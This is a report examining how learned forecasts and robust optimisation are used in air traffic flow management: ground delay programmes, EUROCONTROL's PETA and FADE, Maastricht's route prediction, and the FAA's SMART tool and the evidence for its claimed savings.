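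Here R is any alternative distribution, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in capacity that would turn one distribution into the other. In the worked example, raising the storm probability from 0.3 to 0.45 moves 0.15 of the probability from a capacity of 45 flights to 30, so the distance is 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 flights. The radius ε is the largest forecast error, measured by W, that the plan must allow for. At ε = 0 the two problems are the same, and a larger ε generally leads to more ground delay.

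### Joining learned forecasts to robust planning

The 2025 study by Wu and colleagues combines this method with machine-learning forecasts for 30 major US airports. The team used flight and weather data from 2019 to train separate neural networks for arrivals and departures at each airport. The networks give a probability for every possible capacity in each 15-minute period over the next 12 hours. Airlines record how many aircraft landed, but not how many could have landed, so the researchers inferred capacity from periods when an airport appeared to be full, which made up about a quarter of the year.

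The forecasts were overconfident. At most airports, ranges meant to contain the actual capacity 90% of the time did so only 45% to 75% of the time. The figure was 49% for arrivals at Los Angeles and 93% for arrivals at Memphis. Planners using these forecasts would often make the kind of mistake described above.

The researchers compared three plans on six days, with airborne delay costing three times as much as ground delay. The deterministic plan assumed the highest predicted capacity, the stochastic plan used the forecast probabilities, and the robust plan also allowed for errors in those probabilities. They then simulated capacities 10% to 50% lower than forecast. The table shows the range of savings from the robust plan over the six days.

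| Shortfall in capacity | Saving against stochastic plan | Saving against deterministic plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1% to 0.8% | 40.0% to 45.4% |
| 20% | 3.4% to 5.7% | 40.9% to 46.0% |
| 30% | 7.3% to 10.9% | 43.4% to 46.1% |
| 40% | 9.0% to 14.2% | 42.8% to 45.0% |
| 50% | 10.0% to 15.6% | 39.7% to 44.0% |

The savings over the deterministic plan are large mainly because that plan was so optimistic. At a 10% shortfall, the stochastic plan achieved nearly all of these savings, and the robust plan added almost nothing. Robustness helped only when the forecast greatly overestimated capacity.

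The gains would probably be even smaller in real use. The team chose test days on which the model had greatly overestimated capacity, and the table uses the radius that turned out best for each day and shortfall, which no manager could have known beforehand. The model also treats airports as independent, although one storm can reduce capacity at several neighbouring airports. A forerunner, *Distributionally Robust Ground Delay Programs with Learning-Driven Airport Capacity Predictions* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), tested a single day, 31 December 2019, and found savings of only 0.002% to 0.116% over the stochastic plan.

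The single-airport paper, first released in 2023 and since revised, has a stricter test. The researchers trained a capacity model on Denver data from 2021 and 2022 and chose the radius using only those years. They then calculated what each plan would have cost on 84 later days of severe weather, given the observed capacities. The robust plan cost 2.6% less than the stochastic plan on average and 7.8% less on the worst tenth of days. Classical robust optimisation cost 0.3% more than the stochastic plan on average but 6.3% less on the worst days.

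These savings are modest but more believable than 15.6%. However, the capacity model appears to have used the weather recorded on each test day, which is a form of leakage.

In further simulations in the Denver paper, the robust plan cost less than the stochastic one when average capacity was more than about 2.5% below the forecast. When average capacity matched the forecast but varied more than expected, the stochastic plan still cost less on average, although the robust plan reduced the cost of the worst outcomes. Managers therefore need to know whether their forecasts tend to be too optimistic, as well as how large the errors are.

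Computing time could also limit use of these methods on the day of the flights. For Denver's busiest test day, with 679 flights and 1,000 capacity scenarios, the faster exact method took 66 to 89 minutes. An approximation that considered only the sampled capacities took 20 to 29 minutes, and its savings over the 84 days were almost the same.

### What managers did with a good forecast

All of those savings come from simulations whose costs exclude controller workload. San Francisco provides evidence from actual operations. On 75 to 100 days a year, low cloud threatens to stop aircraft landing side by side on the airport's closely spaced runways, which would cut arrivals from 60 an hour to 30. The cloud usually clears between mid-morning and early afternoon, so the main uncertainty is what time it will clear.

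*Investigating a New Ground Delay Program Strategy for Coping with SFO Stratus* (Clark, 2009) describes an automated system that gave the probability that low cloud at San Francisco airport would clear by each of four times. An evaluation covering 2004 to 2007 found that when the system gave a very high probability, the cloud cleared about as often as predicted. Acting on those forecasts alone could have reduced delays on about 15% of the days with a ground delay programme. Yet delays hardly fell, because managers almost never released flights early. They typically planned programmes to end two hours after the expected clearing, and when they changed a programme, they nearly always made it more restrictive.

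Traffic managers at the Oakland control centre had said they would release flights early if the chance of clearing was around 90%. In the worked example, this would mean holding flights whenever the chance of a storm exceeded 10%, which makes sense if an hour in the air costs ten times as much as an hour on the ground. One reason for such caution, according to Clark, is that airlines receive most of the benefit of an early release, while controllers face the stress, workload and safety risk if too many aircraft arrive. Managers who seemed too cautious when judged by airline costs may have been considering these burdens, which the usual cost ratio omits. But they seldom released flights early even when the forecast chance of clearing was very high, so they may also have doubted the system.

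The next step was a tool, GPSM, that turns the forecast into a recommendation. Reynolds, Clark and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Forecast-Based Decision Support for San Francisco International Airport* as one of the first systematic attempts to use probabilistic weather forecasts in flow decisions. GPSM uses forecasts going back to 1997 to estimate the likely error in the predicted clearing time. It then tests many combinations of start time, end time and arrival rate, and recommends the one with the lowest weighted total of unnecessary ground delay and airborne holding, within set limits on risk.

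*An Operational Evaluation of the Ground Delay Program Parameters Selection Model (GPSM)* (Shisler, Provan and colleagues, 2013) reports two seasons of tests. In 2011 staff ran the tool alongside the real operation without influencing it, and calculated that its advice would have cut the ground delay in initial programmes by 20%. In 2012 managers used it live, and ground delay was 20% lower on days when they followed its advice closely than on days when they did not. The 2012 comparison was not a controlled experiment, and managers may have followed the advice more often on days with simpler weather.

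The 2011 season also revealed a problem that better optimisation could not fix. The forecasting system was designed for ordinary summer cloud, but it produced a forecast whenever its sensors detected low cloud, even on days when a larger weather system had moved in, an example of distribution shift. The system could flag some of these days as less certain, and meteorologists could recognise others, but traffic managers often could not. Staff testing GPSM often had to phone the weather unit at Oakland to ask whether the advice applied that day, and they sometimes found the answers confusing. The team introduced a clearer procedure for 2012, which relied on a person who knew when to disregard the model.

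### Cancelling a programme late

When the cloud clears early, the held flights are still at their departure airports. Clark reports that 3 to 20 landing slots typically go unused before enough aircraft arrive to fill them.

Being able to cancel a programme early still makes it worth starting at a lower probability of a storm. Suppose that, in the worked example, managers learn after half an hour whether the storm is coming. If it isn't, they release the 15 flights at once, and the airport has room for them when they arrive. Holding the flights costs 15 units in a storm but only 7.5 in clear weather, so the threshold for starting a programme falls from 0.4 to 0.25. This advantage disappears if managers are unwilling to shorten programmes, as they usually were at San Francisco.

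The robust models described above fix all take-off times at the start, so they can't account for cancellation. A fully flexible model may change flights' delays with every new forecast, which leaves airlines unable to plan. Wang, Estes and Richard (2026), in *Balancing adaptability and predictability*, propose a compromise in which managers publish a full plan and may revise it up to K times, whenever the weather makes a revision most useful. In their computer tests on ground delay, such plans cost little more than fully flexible ones and clearly less than plans that allowed revisions only at times fixed in advance.

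### Which airline waits

Minimising total cost doesn't determine how that cost should be divided among airlines. Suppose one airline operates 30 of the 45 flights in the worked example and another operates 15. Holding all 15 of the smaller airline's flights has a total cost of 15 units, and so does holding ten of the larger airline's flights and five of the smaller's. Neither the 30-airport model nor the Denver model includes a measure of fairness, although Wu and colleagues cite other research that does.

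Flexibility can also favour some airlines over others. Managers can wait longer to decide about a flight 90 minutes away than about one five hours away, so a flexible plan will tend to hold short flights, and the airlines that operate them will bear more of the delay. Releasing flights early also spreads risk unevenly, because if the cloud stays, the airlines with aircraft already in the air pay for the extra fuel and the diversions. The San Francisco project that Clark describes therefore made sharing risks and rewards fairly among airlines one of its four objectives.

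## Traffic forecasts in daily use in Europe: EUROCONTROL and the Maastricht control centre

European traffic managers plan mainly from filed flight plans, but many flights leave at a different time or take a different route than planned. EUROCONTROL uses machine learning to forecast how long flights will wait before take-off and gives some of these forecasts to airlines. Its Maastricht control centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, uses machine learning to forecast the routes flights will actually take. Traffic managers there use these forecasts to decide when to open and close sectors.

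### What the older system assumes about take-off

The Network Manager's flow system estimates take-off and arrival times for every flight from flight plans, surveillance data and messages from airlines and airports. Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions*, checked these estimates for about two million flights from 2022. The arrival estimates were fairly accurate once an aircraft had taken off, so most of their error before then came from the estimated take-off time.

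One cause is that the system doesn't allow for the minimum time an aircraft needs on the ground between flights. If an aircraft is now due to land at 10:25 and its next flight is planned for 10:30, the system can keep showing 10:30 until the airline reports a delay. Such knock-on delays made up 48% of all delay in Europe in summer 2022, according to airline data in Cappellazzo's *Reactionary Delay and AOP-NOP integration*.

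The system also uses the delay currently assigned by a flow restriction as its estimate of a flight's delay at departure, but this delay often shrinks because the slot-allocation software keeps searching for earlier slots. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict the Evolution of Air Traffic Flow* (Dalmau, Genestier and colleagues, 2021) presents FADE, a model for predicting these changes.

### How the learned forecasts work

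The 2025 system, PETA, combines FADE with two other models. All three use boosted decision trees, as Zhou's delay model does. Knock-on predicts how late a flight will leave its stand, mainly from the time available since the aircraft's previous landing. FADE predicts the final delay of a flight already under a restriction, using the current delay, the number of restrictions, their location and the time left before departure. AirborneTime adjusts the old system's estimate of flying time to account for regular shortcuts, speed changes and congestion near the destination.

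Suppose the aircraft landing at 10:25 usually needs 35 minutes on the ground. Knock-on should then predict a delay of about 30 minutes for the 10:30 flight. If a restriction currently delays that flight by 20 minutes and FADE expects this to fall to 12, PETA uses the larger of the two predictions:

predicted delay = max(30, 12) = 30 minutes.

It doesn't add them, because the aircraft can wait for its slot while the crew prepares it. With 15 minutes of taxiing and 90 minutes in the air, the flight lands at 12:45. PETA then uses that time to predict the aircraft's next departure, and so on through the day. But an aircraft that is late enough to miss its slot needs a new one, possibly much later, and FADE doesn't account for this.

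PETA updates its predictions at irregular intervals. In the evaluation, it made a new prediction each time the flow system issued a message about a flight, for example after a change to its route or assigned delay, or an update from the departure airport.

The developers trained the models on observed weather but used weather forecasts as input for predictions. The tests used only forecasts available at the time, which avoids the leakage described earlier. Training on observed weather also lets one model cover every forecast horizon. The drawback is that the model probably treats a forecast thunderstorm much like one that has already arrived.

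### Errors in the tests and the live trial

The team trained the models on data from January 2022 to February 2023 and tested them on flights within Europe from March to June 2023. The table gives absolute errors in minutes. The 95th percentile is the error that one prediction in 20 exceeded.

| Quantity predicted | Mean error, old | Mean error, new | 95th percentile, old | 95th percentile, new |
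|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure delay without a flow restriction | 10.3 | 6.6 | 34.0 | 18.6 |
| Final delay from a flow restriction | 15.2 | 9.7 | 56.0 | 30.6 |
| Time in the air | 5.0 | 3.4 | 13.6 | 9.3 |

Each mean error fell by about a third, and the largest errors in predicted delay fell by almost half. But the old system was more accurate when an assigned delay stayed the same or grew. In at least a quarter of cases the assigned delay was already correct, while FADE was wrong by 2.5 minutes or more in three-quarters of cases. Dalmau and colleagues attribute this to FADE's lack of information about restrictions elsewhere in the network. The baseline for restricted flights was also fairly easy to beat. Subtracting the usual reduction from each assigned delay would have made it tougher.

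PETA's arrival times were more accurate than the old ones in about two-thirds of predictions, by an average of 14 minutes. In the other third they were less accurate, by an average of 7 minutes. The net gain was about 7 minutes per prediction. Disrupted flights probably carry extra weight in this calculation, because it counts messages rather than flights, and a flight whose delay keeps changing generates more messages.

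The paper shows the errors at each forecast horizon only in graphs. PETA helped most between two and six hours before planned departure. The old estimates were already good closer to departure, and the inputs were less reliable further ahead.

From July 2023 to February 2024, EUROCONTROL ran PETA alongside the old system and offered PETA's predictions to airlines, airports and air traffic services. Operations still relied on the old system, and the team could compare both systems' predictions for the same flight at the same moment. PETA kept the old estimate of taxiing time because no machine-learning replacement was ready.

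PETA's advantage shrank in the later months. The team found that fewer flights were under restrictions, which left FADE less to correct. An engineer watching only the shrinking advantage might have taken it for distribution shift and retrained the models. The team's explanation fits the data, but the paper doesn't report results from a retrained model, which could rule out some real deterioration as well.

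All six organisations that answered a survey about the trial considered PETA better than the Network Manager's predictions or their own. Only four had used it, three of them lightly, and none had based an operational decision on it. The trial therefore shows that PETA was more accurate under live conditions, but not that it reduced delay or prevented an overload.

The team also warned that an error in predicting one flight can cause errors for the same aircraft's later flights. If FADE wrongly predicts a long delay for the first flight of the day, PETA may predict late arrivals for all the others. The researchers had not measured how sensitive each model was to such errors, and they were still investigating why the old system sometimes did better.

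### What airlines and traffic managers can see in 2026

FADE's rollout has gone further than that of the full PETA system. EUROCONTROL's *Forecast of the ATFM delay evolution for a regulated flight (FADE)* (2022) describes a prototype that showed airlines a predicted delay and whether it was likely to rise or fall. According to EUROCONTROL's *iNM Wave 2.3 Release Notes* (2026), all users of its new airline interface were due to get access to FADE from 22 April 2026, whatever their airline code.

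Many flights could benefit from FADE's forecasts. In the first week of June 2026, flow restrictions delayed 41,599 flights, or 17% of the total, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 23 (1-7 June 2026)* (2026). But FADE doesn't change a flight's slot. If it predicts that a 40-minute delay will fall to 10 minutes, the airline boards early and the delay doesn't fall, the passengers may spend half an hour in a parked aircraft. If it predicts no improvement and an earlier slot opens up, the crew may not be ready to take it.

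The same release included a new interface for the local desks that manage traffic flow. A EUROCONTROL (2026) roadmap also dates the interface to April. Staff can use it to simulate a restriction before proposing it, or to see how splitting a sector would change its load. EUROCONTROL also planned to supply sector counts for every minute, because counts over longer intervals can miss short overloads.

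Staff had to complete training before using the new interface, and the old one remained available during the transition, which gave them a fallback if the new one failed. The old interface wouldn't necessarily have protected them from a bad forecast, since both presumably drew on the same central data.

Local systems occasionally report too early that a flight is airborne, or send inaccurate details with the report, and the flow system then wrongly marks the flight as active. The April release was due to prevent reports from control centres along the route from triggering this change. PETA treats the recorded departure of an active flight as fact, so a false report could also affect its predictions for that aircraft's later flights.

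According to Cappellazzo, airports were still asking in 2025 for a standard way to feed the Network Manager's machine-learning predictions into their own software. Meanwhile, EUROCONTROL has been improving the inputs by more conventional means. Airports that join its data-sharing programme link each arriving aircraft to its next departure and send a revised take-off time, often hours ahead. Eleven airports had completed this step, including Heathrow, Frankfurt and both main Paris airports. As more join, the old system should make fewer of the mistakes that Knock-on was built to correct.

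There is less evidence about forecasts made days ahead. According to FlightGlobal, Razvan Bucuroiu, EUROCONTROL's head of airspace capacity, told a conference that a machine-learning model had predicted traffic well, including unscheduled flights and surges around film festivals and sports events. *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction*, which presents doctoral research, reports a route-prediction accuracy of 0.896, against 0.828 for the Network Manager's PREDICT system.

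### Predicting the route at Maastricht

About 80% of the flights at Maastricht are climbing or descending, and the airspace contains many military areas. A flight plan filed hours ahead may take an aircraft around one of these areas, but if the area is inactive when the aircraft arrives, controllers can offer a shorter route. Traffic counts based on flight plans therefore place some flights in the wrong sectors.

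The centre has used neural networks to predict traffic since 2018. In *Bridging Research and Operations* (2023), Santurbano called this the first operational use of AI in air traffic management anywhere. The predictions cover routes and take-off times, and go into iFMP, a planning tool that combines traffic forecasts with staffing and sector layouts. In 2019, Naessens, Belkoura and Wangnick reported that take-off predictions made one hour before planned departure from the stand had errors about 30% lower than the Network Manager's.

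The route model described in Belkoura's *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* (2021) predicts a flight's path up to six hours before the aircraft enters Maastricht's airspace. It uses the original flight plan, the military schedule and fixed details such as the departure and destination airports. The developers converted routes into coordinates and placed military areas on a grid, so that renaming a waypoint or redrawing an area would not break the model. An update in October 2020 added surveillance data on the aircraft's actual track.

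The model also had to respond to changes in military activity, because traffic managers use iFMP to test what would happen if an area opened or closed. Its forecasts therefore depend on an accurate military schedule. If an exercise ends early and nobody updates the schedule, the model may keep predicting routes around an empty area.

Maastricht introduced the model in stages, by traffic flow. It started with flights on an east and south-west flow and added four more flows in December 2019, after controllers had checked the results. By 2021 the model covered 10% to 15% of traffic. The centre built the model on top of its existing hand-written rules, so the remaining flights presumably stayed on the older method.

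The published evidence of improvement is limited. Belkoura gives a graph for one traffic flow during 2020, showing how much closer the predictions were to the flown routes than the flight plans were. Belkoura does not give the remaining error in miles or minutes, or results by how far ahead the predictions were made. The model also predicted only the horizontal path. CANSO, the trade association for air traffic service providers, counted almost 600,000 cases in summer 2024 of flights not keeping to their planned heights. CANSO notes that the resulting unplanned entries can overload one sector while leaving slots unused in another.

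### When a better route gives a worse count

A more accurate route prediction doesn't always improve a sector forecast. Suppose a flight passes one mile north of a sector boundary. A prediction five miles too far north puts it in the right sector, while a prediction two miles too far south puts it in the wrong one. Belkoura reports cases where a more accurate route produced the wrong sequence of sectors.

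Maastricht therefore added a second neural network that predicts whether a flight will skip a sector on its planned route. Controllers may, for example, pass an aircraft directly to the next sector when it would cross only a corner of theirs. If the network predicts a skip, iFMP removes the flight from that sector's count.

Suppose 43 flights plan to enter a sector that can take 40, and two will skip it. If the network correctly removes those two but also removes three that will arrive, the forecast is 38. The supervisor sees no need to split the sector, but 41 aircraft arrive. If instead five flights will skip the sector and the network detects only one, the forecast is 42 when 38 will arrive. Managers may then delay flights or open another sector unnecessarily.

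Belkoura treats an undercount as the more serious mistake, but notes that too many missed skips would make the tool less credible to its users. One way to balance these errors is to decide how much worse it is to leave out a flight that arrives than to include one that doesn't. If it is c times worse, the network should remove a flight only when its probability of skipping the sector is above c / (1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4.

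This caution makes the forecast too high when many flights are uncertain. If ten flights each have a 30% chance of skipping the sector, the network removes none of them, although only seven will arrive on average. Adding up the probabilities would give the correct average, and traffic managers could then add an explicit safety margin. The published design instead makes a yes-or-no prediction for each flight. Belkoura suggests, as a possible improvement, setting the threshold separately for different flows and situations.

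The centre built automatic checks that compare sector counts from the learned models and from flight plans with the actual traffic, which should show whether better route forecasts are leading to better counts. But neither Belkoura's slides nor the PETA paper gives rates of false or missed overload warnings, so the size of the safety benefit is unknown.

### Effects on staffing and restrictions

A few cases show how a better forecast can change a decision. Cappellazzo's slides describe two in which, on the old display, it looked as if managers might have to split a sector. A forecast that included knock-on delays showed much less traffic, and the split proved unnecessary. In two other cases, such forecasts helped managers avoid restricting traffic. These are selected successes, and the slides don't explain how the forecasting model, iDemand, works.

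Timing can matter as much as the total number of flights. In another of Cappellazzo's examples, the tower at Tenerife South could staff an extra position for only 80 minutes on a morning in September 2024. If the forecast put the peak an hour too early, most of those 80 minutes would have passed before the traffic arrived. Managers might then have to delay flights even though they had enough staff to handle the peak.

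Maastricht's overall results are consistent with good planning, but they don't show what effect machine learning had. In 2024 its average delay was 0.20 minutes per flight, and Aviation24.be's *Maastricht handles 1.79 million flights in 2024, sees 5% traffic increase* credited this partly to iFMP. In 2025 traffic grew by 2% and average delay rose to 0.28 minutes, still below the target of 0.31. EUROCONTROL (2026) attributed that result to sufficient staffing and effective planning, without mentioning machine-learning forecasts. Santurbano's 2023 talk appears to be the latest public confirmation that Maastricht uses these forecasts.

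Network-wide savings are just as hard to attribute to machine learning. According to UN aviation agency figures in dpa-AFX's *Air Traffic Flow Management Saved Flying Time, Fuel In The Americas*, a EUROCONTROL programme that plans ahead for bad weather and crowded airspace prevented about 3.1 million minutes of delay from May to August 2026. The figures don't separate the effect of machine learning from that of traffic managers agreeing on measures earlier.

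## The SMART planning tool in the United States: how it works and its first results

The United States began using its own AI planning tool nationwide in November 2026, with much less published evidence than EUROCONTROL has released for its models. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) looks for places where traffic is likely to exceed capacity or storms may block routes, and suggests other routes or departure times. The FAA says it rerouted 180 flights in its first 50 days and saved each about 10 minutes. The FAA has not explained how it calculated these figures, and if they are right, the benefit so far is very small.

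### What the system does

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing systems. The software takes in about 200 data streams, which according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* include weather patterns, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It also uses airline schedules and airport capacity. It forecasts demand, capacity and weather from this data, looks for times and places where they conflict, and suggests changes. It updates the forecasts and suggestions through the day.

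Some of the benefit may come from bringing scattered data together rather than from machine learning. If one display shows a storm, a short-staffed sector and the flights heading for both, a manager may find a better route without a forecast from the software. No published result separates these two effects.

A forecast made an hour before take-off can't reliably predict that two aircraft will lose separation, because leaving one minute late can put an aircraft 8 miles from its predicted position, which is more than the separation minimum. At planning horizons, reducing conflicts mostly means thinning out crowded flows. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford seemed to have this in mind in June when he spoke of thousands of daily "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays. But the FAA also writes that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur", which sounds like a prediction that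 two aircraft will lose separation, and The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) gives an example in which the software predicts that two flights might converge and suggests a change of route.

Daleo, in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, reported that officials hoped SMART would predict airspace conditions up to six months ahead, and that the first demonstration would focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above. At the September launch, Bedford described only "subtle trajectory changes" and weather advisories to the Command Center. He said in October that the FAA would also recommend changes to airlines' schedules, but did not intend to "nationalise" them, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). The published results cover only reroutes, so they provide almost no evidence about forecasts made weeks or months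 ahead.

### The system it belongs to and the product it resembles

SMART is part of a larger project to replace the ageing Traffic Flow Management System, the software that American traffic managers use to plan ground delay programmes, reroutes and other measures. Bedford has said that the old system has performance problems and is hard to maintain. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* sets out a five-year plan to replace it. In June the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, described FMDS as the future backbone of the Command Center and SMART as an enhancement within FMDS that would use its data.

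SMART has arrived before FMDS, the main system it is meant to enhance. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA had picked out SMART as something it could test with airlines while FMDS was still in development, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. SMART presumably takes its traffic data from older systems for now, so its performance could improve or worsen when FMDS replaces them.

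Both come from Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company that already sells a tool called Flyways to airlines. Flyways serves dispatchers, the airline employees who plan each flight and support its pilots from the ground. It combines forecasts of weather, wind, turbulence and traffic, and proposes routes that should save time or fuel. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that Alaska Airlines became its first airline user in 2021 and that ASI has since worked with Delta and United. The dispatcher chooses the route, and the airline still submits it to the FAA for approval.

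*Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, an NPR interview with ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, published by KUNR, describes SMART as similar to Flyways. How much software the two tools share isn't public, and this matters for oversight. An airline can refuse a route that SMART suggests, but if its dispatcher checks the route in Flyways and both tools use the same storm forecast, the check won't reveal an error in that forecast.

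### From three contenders to 22 centres

In spring 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that three companies were working with the FAA on the software, according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*. They were ASI and two much larger firms, Palantir and Thales. On 22 June the FAA announced that ASI had won the contract, which is worth $875,950,000 over 12 years and covers both FMDS and SMART. OrangeSlices AI's *ASI beats out 11 to win $876M* (2026) reports 12 bidders, so the three named companies had probably reached a later stage.

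The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September with flights at the three main airports around Washington. It extended the tool to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and on 10 November to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle traffic between airports. Members of Congress objected that the November expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. On 1 December Bedford said the FAA was still validating the tool with airlines. Duffy had suggested at the launch that travellers might see a gradual improvement by the summer of 2027.

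### The path of one recommendation

An airline might file a wide detour around a line of storms for a noon flight from Atlanta to Washington. If SMART forecasts that a gap in the line will stay open long enough for the flight to pass through, it suggests that shorter route.

The suggestion goes first to the SMART office in Washington. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that the office is staffed around the clock. FAA specialists there review the data and send recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. According to Pope (2026) in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, the Command Center then passes each recommendation to the facilities responsible for the airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on it. Some news reports say that controllers make this decision, but Buckendorf describes the users as traffic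 managers, and the FAA refers to "local leadership".

If the facilities accept the reroute, it goes to the airline's dispatcher, who can also reject it (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A dispatcher might do so because the aircraft wouldn't have enough fuel to go around the storms if the gap closed.

Four people or teams have now checked the suggestion. If each check took five minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots would have travelled 10 nautical miles by the end. The FAA has not published how long approval usually takes.

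The controller probably sees no sign that SMART was involved. Bedford told the subcommittee that SMART operates separately from the systems installed in towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over separation. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reported that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If the Atlanta flight changes its route before departure, the controller presumably receives an ordinary flight plan. If the aircraft is already flying, the controller has to issue the new route, as for any other reroute.

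This arrangement should keep a fault in SMART from corrupting a radar display or silencing a conflict alert. But if SMART forecasts too little traffic in a sector, managers may reroute more flights into that sector than its controller can handle.

The local manager knows which sectors are open and who is working, and so is well placed to prevent reroutes from overloading a sector. But ten reroutes that look harmless individually can overload a sector together, so the manager needs to see their combined effect. The risk is remote with a handful of reroutes a day across the country. It would grow if the FAA used SMART for hundreds of flights a day, and staff would also have less time to examine each suggestion.

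### What is not public about the models

SMART uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, according to Davis. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reported that Duffy has called it "dumb AI". These descriptions explain little, and the FAA and ASI have not published the type of model, the data they trained it on, or its errors at different forecast horizons. ASI's *Company* describes only in general terms turning imperfect signals into a "living model" of the present and the likely future.

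People outside the project can't look up SMART's average error or its largest errors, as they can for the departure delays predicted by EUROCONTROL's PETA system. They also can't find out how often SMART's congestion forecasts are false alarms. It's unclear whether SMART's users see probabilities or single numbers. A manager deciding whether to send a flight through a gap in a storm would want to know whether the gap has a 95% or a 60% chance of staying open.

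Accepting SMART's suggestions also changes the traffic it forecast, so judging its forecasts fairly would require a record of each original forecast, the decision and the result. The FAA may well keep such a record but has not released one.

### Thirty hours in fifty days

The FAA announced SMART's results on 10 November, along with the tool's national expansion. The agency credited SMART with a part in rerouting 180 flights. On average, each flight saved 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel, which makes 30 hours and a little under 14,400 gallons in total. Over the 50 days since launch, SMART helped reroute an average of 3.6 flights a day and saved 36 minutes a day. For comparison, Alaska Airlines alone operates about 1,500 flights a day.

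The FAA deliberately started in a limited area, so the small total isn't a sign of failure. Comparing the 30 hours with the $875 million contract doesn't make sense either, because most of the contract's 12 years lie ahead and it also pays for a new flow system. But the results are too small to show up in national delay figures, so any evidence of a benefit has to come from the individual flights.

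Sources disagree about where those flights took place. Pope places all 180 in the Washington area, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, links them to the first deployment there. The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* reports nearly 180 flights "across the U.S." The second version is more likely, because Delta told the Atlanta paper that FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations on 4 November alone. If each of those moved one flight, that day in the Atlanta area accounted for more than a quarter of the total, and the other 49 days averaged fewer than three reroutes each.

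The only published acceptance rate, 86%, also comes from that day and was reported by an airline that supports the project. Nobody has given a national figure for rejected suggestions or explained why the Atlanta managers turned down eight. Even if the 86% is reliable, the software's own success rate could be much lower, because staff at the SMART office and the Command Center had already had the chance to remove bad suggestions. The rate also doesn't show whether local managers accepted suggestions because they were good or because they assumed the other two offices had checked them.

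### Ten minutes compared with what?

The FAA's average depends on how long each flight would have taken without SMART, which nobody can observe. In the earlier example of the flight from Atlanta, suppose the filed detour would take 110 minutes, SMART predicts 100 for the route through the gap, and the flight actually takes 104. Suppose also that without SMART, a controller would have noticed the gap and offered a shortcut, for a flying time of 106 minutes. The saving is 10 minutes if analysts subtract the predicted time from the filed time, 6 if they subtract the actual time from the filed time, and 2 if they subtract the actual time from the 106 minutes the flight would have taken without SMART.

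Such shortcuts are common, as at Maastricht, so any estimate that treats the filed route as the alternative will tend to exaggerate the saving.

Estimates based on SMART's own predictions would have another bias. Planning software compares many routes and suggests the one with the shortest predicted time. Some of those predictions will be too low by chance, and the software is more likely to suggest the routes with the largest underestimates. The average predicted saving would then be larger than the actual saving, even if the model's errors across all routes averaged zero.

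The FAA has reported no comparison group. A fair one would be relatively easy to create, because these reroutes are optional and mainly save time. The SMART office could randomly withhold one in five of its ready-to-send suggestions and compare the flying times of the two groups. Of 180 suggestions, 144 would go ahead and 36 would not. If flying times on similar routes otherwise had a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 4.4 minutes either way, which is small enough to tell a 10-minute saving from none. A gentler option is to run the tool for a season without acting on it, as staff did with GPSM at San Francisco in 2011.

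Saving time on individual flights also doesn't necessarily reduce total delay. When an airport is full, a flight that arrives sooner may take a landing slot from another aircraft, which then has to wait. The shorter route still saves fuel for the first flight, but total delay falls only if the slot would otherwise have gone unused.

### The flight from Tampa to Dallas

One of the government's own examples leaves open whether saving time for one flight delayed another. The transportation department told The Dallas Morning News that a cargo flight from Tampa was due to reach Dallas/Fort Worth when demand exceeded capacity. SMART suggested a shorter route to the south, and the flight arrived 12 minutes early. Everyone may have gained if it landed before the rush, but if it landed during the rush, another flight may have lost 12 minutes. The department didn't give the date or the operator, so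 outsiders can't check which happened.

Neither airport is near Washington, so the flight is a strange result for a Washington trial. The October expansion probably explains it, since a flight leaving Tampa starts in Florida airspace, most of which the Miami and Jacksonville centres manage.

The size of the saving is also uncertain. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports an FAA example in which a flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. This and the earlier example may describe two different flights, or the same flight measured in two ways, since an aircraft that lands 12 minutes early instead of 30 minutes late has saved 42 minutes.

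Officials have publicised other individual flights, including one from Atlanta that saved an hour and, in a "daily SMART update" from Duffy, a Frontier flight out of Charlotte. A few large savings don't account for the 10-minute average, since without those of 60 and 42 minutes the other 178 flights would still average 9.5. But examples chosen by the tool's promoters don't show how many reroutes saved no time or made a flight longer. Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for a dispatchers' union, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART's effect "remains to be seen".

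### The storm and the 19 diversions

Bedford also told the subcommittee about a storm near Washington that moved faster than the FAA's weather information showed. Nineteen flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around the storm.

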